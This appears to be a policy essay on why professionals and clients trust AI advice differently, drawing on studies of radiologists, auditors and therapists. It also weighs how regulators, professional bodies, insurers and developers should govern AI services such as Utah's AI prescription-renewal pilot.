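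The advice was the same under both labels, so errors in it can't explain the radiologists' lower ratings. They may have believed that AI is generally less accurate, or they may have resented software that does their job. The other doctors have less of their work at stake in reading chest X-rays, which fits status protection, but they may also know less about the mistakes AI makes when reading them. The label had no reliable effect on the diagnoses in either group. More than a quarter of the radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the radiologists gave answers they thought were socially acceptable.

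It is hard to learn much from people's guesses about whether advice came from an AI, as a study of therapists shows. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) asked 43 Swedish clinicians, nearly all psychologists, to rate replies to readers' letters in a newspaper advice column. Some replies came from the column's experts and others from GPT-4. The clinicians couldn't tell them apart and on the whole preferred the AI's, yet about 94% preferred whichever reply they believed an expert had written. That isn't clear evidence of a strong bias against AI, because the study didn't assign those beliefs at random. A psychologist who finds a reply cold may conclude that a machine wrote it, in which case her low opinion of the reply caused the guess.

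Hiding the source sometimes fails. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, physicians outperformed ChatGPT on questions about medicines, but all three evaluators, who also co-wrote the paper, could reliably tell which answers came from ChatGPT. The simplest way to find out whether the blinding worked is to ask raters to guess the source, as the Swedish team did.

Comparable ratings by financial advisers are harder to find. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) compares AI advice with that of professional advisers. Most of the AI models tested recommended safer portfolios than the advisers did, which could cost an investor up to £42,000 for every £100,000 over 20 years, though advisers' fees used up much of their advantage. These results are useful to clients but don't show what advisers think of AI.

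### Auditors who felt their skills were losing value

The closest tests in finance that label advice as coming from AI or a human involve auditors, who check companies' accounts and answer to regulators. In *Man Versus Machine* (2022), Commerford, Dennis and colleagues gave auditors evidence that contradicted a company's own estimates. Auditors who received it from their firm's AI asked for smaller corrections than those who received it from a human specialist.

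The experiments in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) come closer to showing why. Experienced auditors ranked their professional skills, and most put data analysis and IT near the bottom. Some then wrote about their weakest skill and others about their strongest. All of them then reviewed a company's aggressive assumption about the value of an asset, with advice from a specialist that pointed out the problem. The versions of the advice differed only in how much the specialist had relied on AI.

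Auditors who had written about their weakest skill gave less weight to the advice that relied heavily on AI, but those who had written about their strongest skill didn't. The AI's record and the auditors' legal duties were the same for both groups, so neither can explain why a short piece of writing changed their judgement. Fear of liability would have had the opposite effect, because auditors who discounted the advice were more willing to accept the company's aggressive figure, which is what gets auditors into trouble.

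This is the most direct causal evidence for status protection, but it concerns auditors' self-regard, not their income. Asking auditors to dwell on their weaknesses may also have created a worry they rarely have at work. A second experiment partly addresses that concern. Auditors who wrote about their strengths gave the AI-heavy advice more weight than a neutral group did, which suggests that some auditors discount it even without a reminder of their weaknesses. But writing about their strengths may simply have made them more agreeable.

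The auditors' clients responded differently. According to the Wisconsin School of Business, managers at companies that already used AI settled on a figure nearly 20% closer to the auditor's recommendation when the evidence came from AI than when it came from a person. Managers at other companies trusted the two sources almost equally. A lack of good alternatives to AI can't explain this, because the managers had an auditor in both cases. But the auditors and the managers took part in different experiments, so their responses aren't strictly comparable.

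### Clients mark down AI too

Clients sometimes rate advice lower when they know it comes from AI, so a professional who does the same isn't necessarily protecting her own interests. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), people trusted AI-written health information more than information from professionals, whatever the label, but they also trusted information labelled as human more than information labelled as AI.

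Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, tested the effects of the source label and the writing style separately. They showed 285 American adults the same financial recommendation written in the style of an AI, a certified financial planner or an online community, with the right label, the wrong label or none. Style affected people's opinions more widely than the label did, and they liked the planner's style best even when the advice had no label.

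Researchers need to subtract an AI label's effect on clients from its effect on professionals. If the label lowers radiologists' ratings by 0.5 points and patients' ratings of the same advice by 0.3, only the remaining 0.2 points could come from something particular to radiologists.

### Comparisons within a profession

Another approach is to compare the same kind of professional in different situations, especially on tasks where the explanations make different predictions. Searching documents for a court case is one such task, because lawyers can easily spot a wrong result but would lose billable hours by using AI. Their growing use of AI for it is evidence against the income-protection explanation, although clients who refuse to pay for those hours may have left them little choice. Doctors' preference for using AI on paperwork doesn't help much, because every explanation that concerns professionals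 predicts it.

Researchers can also separate the causes by changing who sees the result. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, distinguishes a manager's decision about whether to sell an asset from the decision about what value to report to investors and regulators. Both can depend on the same forecast, so if a manager relies on an algorithm for only one of them, the forecast's accuracy can't explain the difference. The cause could be accountability to outsiders or the different skills that the decisions require.

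Professionals also use AI in their private lives. A doctor who asks a chatbot about her own rash has the same medical knowledge as she does at work, but no patient who could sue her and no fee to lose. If she acts on its answers at home but not at work, her knowledge of its errors can't be the only reason for her caution at work. She may be worried about lawsuits or her reputation, her hospital may not allow the software, or she may think it right to take risks with her own skin that she wouldn't take with a patient's. A lawyer who asks the same chatbot about a rash is an ordinary client. Comparing such lawyers with other clients of similar income and education would show whether people who become professionals are more cautious to begin with.

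Salaried and self-employed professionals differ in at least two ways, liability and pay. A hospital usually pays claims against its salaried radiologists, and their pay may not depend on how many scans they read. A radiologist who owns a practice buys her own insurance and earns more by reading more scans. If she used less AI, either liability or pay could be the reason. She might instead use more, since she keeps any money it saves. Comparing radiologists in one hospital who are covered by the same insurer but paid in different ways would remove the difference in liability, though those who chose to be paid per scan may differ from the rest.

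*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) describes a field experiment at a large European savings bank, which gave bankers the final say over an AI's investment advice before it reached customers. The bankers didn't make the advice worse by overruling it, though they might have if they had been defending their status. But their employer had brought in the AI, and employees may hesitate to overrule a system their employer wants.

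### Comparisons between countries

New Zealand's public accident scheme compensates patients injured by treatment, who generally can't sue for compensation as they could in Australia. If New Zealand's doctors were no more willing than Australia's to follow unusual AI advice, fear of being sued would probably not be the main obstacle. A difference between the two groups of doctors would be harder to interpret, because New Zealand's doctors can still face disciplinary proceedings and the two countries pay their doctors differently.

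Many British hospital specialists treat both National Health Service and private patients, so their use of AI in the two jobs can be compared. The state covers claims over their NHS work, but they must arrange their own cover for private work. A specialist brings the same knowledge and professional pride to both. If she followed AI less often in her private work, liability could be the reason, but private patients also pay her directly and may expect her personal judgement.

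The American military hospitals discussed earlier avoid this problem, because the same doctors treated soldiers who couldn't sue and their relatives, who could. Researchers could compare how often those doctors overruled an AI for each group. But Congress has since allowed soldiers to claim compensation from the military, so the contrast is now weaker.

Surveys in different countries also need to describe the same AI. When Tacconelli and colleagues gave their chemotherapy story to Americans and Germans, they described the AI as a routine hospital tool. Otherwise, one group might have pictured an experimental program and the other something doctors use every day.

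### An experiment that would separate the causes

An experiment could vary each cause at random. It would give 800 doctors and 800 patients 20 short medical cases each. For each case, participants would write down what they would do, read an AI's advice and then make a final decision. A panel of specialists would confirm beforehand that the advice was right in 16 cases and wrong in four. Everyone would earn the same small bonus for each right decision.

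Separate coin tosses would decide the conditions for each participant:

- **Liability (doctors only).** Half the doctors start with $200 and lose $100 if mock jurors find one of their wrong decisions unreasonable. The rest can't lose money.
- **Income (doctors only).** Half see the cases as paid appointments, and half see the same cases as unpaid messages from patients.
- **Feedback.** Half learn after ten cases how often the AI and a group of specialists have been right.
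- **Source.** Half know that an AI wrote the advice, and half don't know who wrote it.
- **Alternatives.** Half can put one question to another doctor before each final decision.

The main outcome would be how often people switch to the AI's advice when their first answer was different, measured separately for right and wrong advice. Suppose patients switch to right advice 70% of the time and to wrong advice 60% of the time, while doctors switch 70% and 20% of the time. The doctors rely on the AI less overall only because they catch more of its errors, so liability and status aren't needed to explain the difference. If doctors switch to right advice only 40% of the time, they are rejecting good advice that patients accept. If that rate rises to 55% among doctors who can't lose money, liability accounts for half of the 30-point difference between doctors and patients.

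As a second outcome, doctors would say after each case whether a patient could safely act on the AI's advice without seeing a doctor. This is the use of AI that worries them most. If doctors say yes more often for unpaid messages than for paid appointments about the same problem, their answers can't be based only on safety.

Each coin toss would compare 400 doctors with 400 others. If doctors' switching rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of five points. Combined effects would be harder to detect. A doctor who worries about both lawsuits and income may not change her behaviour until both worries are gone, and the experiment would reliably detect this only if the extra effect was at least about ten points. Recruiting 800 doctors would also be expensive, and Agarwal and colleagues' X-ray experiment had only 227 radiologists.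 Losing $100 is much less frightening than a lawsuit, so the experiment would probably still understate the effect of liability.

### How much we can attribute to each cause today

We can't yet say how much of the difference in trust each cause explains, because survey results conflict on whether professionals or clients trust AI more. For narrower differences, the evidence supports some rough judgements.

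Doctors' knowledge is enough to justify their objection to patients using AI alone for clinical judgement, though it may not be what motivates them. Clients' willingness to act on AI they only half trust probably has more to do with what other help they can get. But that isn't the whole explanation, because richer Americans use health chatbots more than poorer ones do.

Status measurably affects how auditors weigh advice. In the clearest medical test, radiologists gave lower ratings but their diagnoses did not change, so it is hard to attribute much of doctors' day-to-day reliance to status. Status may matter more when professions lobby over who can give advice, but that is difficult to study by experiment.

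Doctors respond to the threat of lawsuits, but it is uncertain whether that makes them follow AI more or less, and the military study couldn't show which.

Some of the difference may come from professionals' general confidence in their own judgement, like that of the national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' experiment, rather than from distrust of AI. A study that measures only how professionals respond to AI can't separate the two.

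## Who should set the rules on oversight and adoption

When doctors object to patients using AI alone, legislators should give the objection a lot of weight if it is based on knowing how often AI errs, and less if it is based on the prospect of losing work. Researchers can't yet separate the two motives, so it is safer to ask which parts of a rule need a professional's judgement.

### Four questions inside one rule

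In January 2026 Utah authorised an AI system, built by the company Doctronic, that renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) calls it the first American system for AI drug prescriptions. The drugs include treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The AI can't start a new drug or change a dose. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). A state deciding whether to allow this has to answer four questions, and no single group is the best judge of all of them.

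The state needs to know how often the AI renews prescriptions it should have refused. Clinicians have to judge which renewals were mistakes and how dangerous they were. But someone independent should choose the sample and count the results, because the company benefits if few mistakes are found, and doctors who compete with it may benefit if many are.

The state also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and patients can reasonably disagree about that. Suppose one AI renewal in 200 is a mistake that costs the patient $1,000. Including the $4 fee, each renewal then costs him $9 on average. A patient who can get the same renewal by calling his own clinic is better off doing that. A patient who would lose $80 in wages to see a doctor is better off using the AI, even if the doctor never makes a mistake. A doctor can tell both patients the error rate, but she doesn't know better than they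 do how much $80 matters to them.

Some harm falls on people who had no part in the choice. An unnecessary course of antibiotics helps resistant bacteria spread. If the course is worth $20 to a patient with a sore throat and costs everyone else $30, he will want it, although society is $10 worse off. A litigant who uses a chatbot to file dozens of hopeless motions also wastes the court's time and the other side's money. A public authority has to set the limit in these cases, because the person who benefits doesn't bear all the harm. Renewing a blood pressure pill harms almost nobody else, so harm to others should rarely be a reason to prevent it.

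Finally, a rule that requires human review works only if reviewers have enough time. If a careful check of one renewal takes three minutes, a physician can do 160 in an eight-hour day. A company that sends her 400 leaves her 72 seconds for each. Reviewers know how long careful checks take, and a professional body is well placed to collect that information.

### What each side wants

In June 2026, 53% of American adults thought they had little or no say over whether their doctors use AI, according to an analysis that Pew Research Center published in August. Sixty-three per cent wanted more say, and only 21% were comfortable with what they had. About 80% wanted their doctor's office to tell them when AI analyses a scan, makes a diagnosis or explains a lab result, and 64% wanted to know when it is used for prescription refills. Forty-six per cent weren't sure whether a doctor had ever used AI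 in their care.

Verasight's *Many Americans want permission before AI is used in their healthcare*, a poll of 1,000 adults in November 2025, found that 54% wanted to give permission every time their healthcare system used AI for things like diagnosis. Another 32% only wanted to know about it, and 14% wanted neither. Requiring permission every time, rather than just notice, would therefore go further than nearly half of adults want.

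Clinicians would rather have their own organisations set the rules. Rao, Nwokemodo-Ihejirika and colleagues (2026) surveyed 335 health professionals and researchers, about two-thirds of them fully trained physicians, in January and February 2025 for *Attitudes Toward Large Language Models in Health Care*. Asked who should regulate language models in healthcare, with more than one answer allowed, 65% named professional associations, 60% hospitals and other healthcare organisations, 52% government agencies and 29% technology companies. Only 20% favoured letting technology companies regulate themselves, and 67% had no confidence at all in current oversight.

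The researchers invited 22,918 people from the mailing list of a hospital innovation centre in Boston, and fewer than 1.5% completed the survey. People who sign up for such a list probably like new technology more than most clinicians do, so their reluctance to rely on technology companies is more striking. But with so few replies, the percentages may not represent even the people on the list. Rao and colleagues stress that they measured what clinicians want, not which arrangement works best. The question covered healthcare in general, so we can't tell whether these clinicians also want their associations to control what patients ask a chatbot at home.

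### The dispute over Utah's trial

Utah has tried letting a government office decide over a professional body's objections. The legislature created the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can set aside a state rule for one company for up to 12 months if the agency that enforces the rule agrees, and can then extend the arrangement twice, by 12 months each time.

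The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the Doctronic trial only after it had begun. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the trial immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill calls for a new review of the dose, the side effects and the patient's other medicines. Without that review, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

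Officials refused the board's request the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce noted that a physician was still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. It also described the board's role as advisory and objected that the board should have approved its letter in a public meeting. The board later did so unanimously, according to minutes published by the State of Utah. A working group from the board now meets regularly with the AI office and comments on new proposals.

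The board had a good case for being consulted. The office has since removed two drugs from Doctronic's list of 190: butalbital, a headache medicine that can cause dependence, and flecainide, a heart drug that can itself trigger dangerous heart rhythms. Whoever raised the problem, practising clinicians are the people most likely to notice risky drugs on such a list.

The board's case for stopping the trial was weaker. Its letter didn't estimate how many patients would run out of medicine if the service closed. It also compared the AI with a clinician who reassesses the patient at every refill, but busy clinics often renew prescriptions without seeing the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes the more useful comparison when it considers whether Doctronic should have to consult patients' existing health records. It weighs the benefits of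 those records against the information that American clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription.

The office has its own biases, because its job is to foster innovation as well as protect the public, and a failed trial would be embarrassing. In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* presentation, it asked the board for help with about 40 new proposals, which is a lot for a small office to judge. It also can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, one of the legal scholars behind the chemotherapy scenarios, asks in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) whether an AI that prescribes is a medical device that needs clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration.

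### What the trial has measured

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. A second physician looked at the rest, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate. Physicians called the AI overly cautious in 31% of the cases it escalated to them.

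Out of 1,000 requests, the AI recommends renewing 720. The first physician hesitates over about 65 of these, and the second would have renewed 43 of the 65, leaving about 22 that neither physician would approve on the information the AI had gathered. If the 31% applies to all of the other 280 cases, the AI was needlessly cautious in about 87 of them, roughly four times as often as it was too lenient.

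Whether that balance is right depends on how much harm each mistake does. If an unnecessary delay costs a patient $20 and a wrong renewal costs $500, the 87 delays would cost $1,740 and the 22 wrong renewals would cost $11,000. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The AI office says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less, but a service that turns away fewer people will presumably attract more customers. This setting affects how much risk patients bear, so the company shouldn't change it alone.

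The state told the board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is reassuring only if the reviewers are usually right, and doctors who agree may share a bad habit. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has since started an independent evaluation.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office had heard of no serious safety incidents after about three months. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found weaknesses, and the office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefit.

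The office has also increased the evidence it requires. It originally planned to let Doctronic move to lighter review after 250 renewals in total, little more than one for each of the 190 drugs. It now requires 250 for each group of drugs. Even if all 250 were correct, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.2%. Seven months after the launch, physicians were still reviewing every renewal. The trial was due to end in October 2026 unless the office extended it.

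Utah has gone further by letting adults with mild or moderate acne get a first prescription for a cream or gel through Nolla Health's AI app. Physicians approve each prescription in advance for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. One hundred patients without a mistake would rule out only error rates above about 3%, but a poor choice of acne cream usually does little harm, so the state can accept weaker evidence than it should require for heart drugs.

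Regulators have also experimented with the rules on legal and financial advice. Arizona's supreme court, which regulates the state's lawyers, has let non-lawyers own law firms since 2021. It has licensed more than 100 such firms, including one that the accounting firm KPMG opened in 2025. Outside owners can pay for software that a small partnership couldn't afford, though each firm still needs a lawyer responsible for compliance. Utah's supreme court began a broader experiment in 2020 and later narrowed it.

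Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has allowed a service called targeted support since April 2026. A firm can suggest the same step, such as paying more into a pension, to a group of customers in similar circumstances, without the full assessment that a financial adviser would make. The suggestion will fit some of them worse than personal advice would, but so few Britons take regulated advice that for most customers the alternative is no advice.

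### Leaving it to clients, insurers or developers

People who ask a general-purpose chatbot for advice already set their own rules, because nobody has to check the answer. The main argument for leaving them alone is that they bear the harm of both a wrong answer and no answer, so they have good reason to weigh the two. Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare*, a poll from May 2026, found that 63% of American adults would trust only a human to adjust their medicines. If a legislature turned that preference into a ban, many of the other 37% would lose an option they might want, while the 63% would gain little because they can already refuse.

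Clients choose badly if they can't recognise wrong answers, though, and most can't. Free choice may also be least useful to the people who most need help. Yam and colleagues found that 86% of upper-income Americans were open to AI handling prescription refills, compared with 59% of lower-income Americans. The patients who struggle to pay for a visit are therefore less willing to try a $4 renewal. In Utah's trials, patients can at least reverse their choice more easily, by asking for a human at any point without giving a reason.

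Utah also relies on courts and insurers. Patients in its trials keep their right to sue, and companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Before treating anyone, a company must set aside its own money for claims or buy malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI. An insurer that expects many claims will charge more or refuse coverage, which can make a dangerous product too expensive to sell before regulators finish studying it. But insurers respond to expected claims, which can miss harm spread across many patients. If an AI's mistakes cost 1,000 patients $200 each, the total harm is $200,000, but hardly any of them will hire a lawyer over $200.

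Developers know most about how their systems behave, and they can correct a fault for every user at once. Nolla restricts its AI to treatments that physicians have approved beforehand, so it can't make one up. But developers gain from every new user and pay for errors only if a court or a contract requires it. In October 2025 OpenAI revised its usage policies to forbid using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without a licensed professional's involvement. ChatGPT still answers medical and legal questions, so the policy mostly shifts responsibility to users, few of whom have read it. Utah uses developers' knowledge more sensibly by letting a company propose its own safety benchmarks, which the AI office and the licensing agency have to approve. The state then publishes the result.

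### When human review is worth requiring

Human review is the most popular safeguard, and most of Pew's respondents want it. *Digital Health Competence and Attitudes Toward AI Among Health Care Professionals* notes that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI in healthcare. Human review is also expensive. Suppose a physician whose time is worth $150 an hour spends three minutes checking each renewal, which costs $7.50, and catches 80% of the AI's errors, each of which would have cost $600. The table shows the results of checking 1,000 renewals.

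| AI's error rate | Errors she catches | Harm prevented | Cost of her time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | $24,000 | $7,500 |
| 2% | 16 | $9,600 | $7,500 |
| 1% | 8 | $4,800 | $7,500 |

Checking every renewal is worthwhile if the AI errs more than about 1.6% of the time. For a drug where a mistake costs $10,000, checking is worthwhile if the error rate is above 0.1%. If a legislature requires review of every renewal forever, physicians will therefore waste time on the safest drugs. Dropping review for all drugs at the same time would be reckless because some are much more dangerous than others.

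A company that charges $4 can pay for only 96 seconds of this physician's time. If a state required permanent physician review, the company would have to raise its price, lose money or hurry its reviewers.

Checking a sample is the obvious compromise, and Utah plans to move towards it in stages. A physician who checks 100 of the 1,000 renewals will miss most errors, but she can notice when the AI gets worse. If its error rate rose from 1% to 5% after an update, she would catch about four errors in the sample instead of the usual one or none. The company could then go back to full review until it fixed the problem.

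Reviewers catch errors when they have time, something independent to check against and the authority to say no. They do worse when errors are rare. If an AI errs once in 500 renewals, a physician who checks 160 a day will see about one error every three days, and it is hard to stay alert for errors that infrequent.

Regulators can also reward bad reviewing by accident. For AI that starts new treatments, Utah requires physicians to agree with the AI at least 95% of the time before a company can move to lighter review. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a careful reviewer will agree with it in about 95% of cases, and one who approves everything without reading will agree in 100%. The state's other condition, that the AI has never missed a case in which its rules required it to stop, is more useful. Regulators could also plant wrong renewals among the real ones, before any reach a pharmacy,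 and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

Reviewers can be blamed for errors they had no realistic chance of catching. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In Utah, a licensed physician's name goes on every prescription, including those in later phases that no physician has looked at, so a patient can always find someone accountable. But the physician may have to defend her licence over a renewal she never saw, even if the company's insurer pays the patient. A fairer rule would hold her responsible for the cases she reviews and the instructions she gave the AI, and the company responsible for the rest.

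### What warnings and notices can do

Warnings cost much less than reviewers, but they may not protect anyone. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people about ten short passages each, on finance, health or AI. Some passages had no disclaimer, and others had one in small or bold type at the end or in a banner at the top. Participants' average trust rating for the passages was 3.94 out of 5. The position of the disclaimer made no reliable difference to how much people said it had influenced them.

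More surprisingly, some participants wrote that they took a disclaimer on AI information as a sign of honesty. One said it had increased their confidence because the AI seemed aware of its limits. This is plausible for a credence good, because admitting a weakness can look like a sign of quality.

The evidence is thin, though, because the rise in confidence appears in a few comments and not in the ratings. The ratings can't have measured influence well either, since participants who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, nearly as high as the 3.26 for a banner at the top. Most participants were also highly educated men. This study isn't enough reason to ban disclaimers, but legislators also shouldn't assume that adding one protects users.

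A notice that AI is involved serves a different purpose from a warning that it may be wrong. The notice lets a patient ask questions or ask for a human, so it can be useful even if his trust doesn't change. Utah already requires such a notice when people deal with AI in a regulated occupation. But if clinics gave notice of every use, patients would probably stop reading the notices. It would be better to concentrate on scans, diagnoses and lab results, the uses most people want to know about.

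A warning helps most when it corrects a mistaken belief. Clients have read "This may be inaccurate" so often that they learn nothing new from it. The AI's error rate on their kind of question would be more useful, since mock jurors judged a radiologist differently once they knew how often her software missed things. It would also help to state plainly that nobody will compensate them, which most British consumers don't know. A regulator could first test the wording by giving people a mixture of right and wrong answers, with and without the warning. It should require the warning only if people who see it follow fewer of the wrong answers and still follow nearly all of the right ones.

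### Should whoever pays for errors make the rules?

Professionals can argue that they should set the rules on AI, including how much checking is enough, because they bear the consequences when something goes wrong. This is a good argument when it concerns AI that a professional uses in her own practice. She answers for the result, so a hospital or law firm shouldn't force her to act on advice she doesn't believe.

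It doesn't work for clients who use AI alone, because they bear the losses themselves. By the professionals' own principle, those clients should decide.

Paying for errors also gives people a reason to ignore the harm done when someone gets no help. Suppose 1,000 patients need a prescription renewal. If they use the AI, it makes 10 mistakes that cost $3,000 each, or $30,000 in all. Without the AI, 900 get their renewal from a clinic, and the other 100 run out of medicine and suffer $1,000 of harm each, or $100,000 in all. Someone who had to pay only for the AI's mistakes would ban it, leaving the patients $70,000 worse off. Economists have long made a similar complaint about drug regulators, who get the blame for approving a harmful drug but rarely for delaying a useful one.

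The five possible rule-setters feel these two costs very differently.

| Rule-setter | What it loses when the AI errs | What it loses when people go without help |
|---|---|---|
| Professional bodies | Members' money and licences, if a member was involved | Little, and members may gain fees |
| Clients | Their health, money or case, less any compensation | The full value of the help |
| Courts and insurers | Insurers pay claims | Almost nothing |
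| Government regulators | Public confidence | Usually nothing, because few people notice |
| AI developers | Compensation and reputation, if anyone can hold them responsible | Sales |

Only clients and developers lose much when people go without help, so developers tend to present the need as large. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 Americans die preventably each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, and he attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. His company sells an AI that renews prescriptions, which can't help people who simply forget their pills.

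Professionals care about people who go without help, and some treat the results. A doctor in an emergency department sees patients whose blood pressure got out of control because nobody renewed their prescriptions. But she can care about these patients without knowing how many there are, and licensing boards and insurers have little reason to count them.

A state could require any body that asks it to restrict an AI service to estimate how many people use the service, what they would do without it and how often that alternative goes wrong. It could require the same estimates from companies that ask for permission. If the Utah board's letter had included such estimates, officials would have had to reply with evidence about benefits, which they did not yet have.
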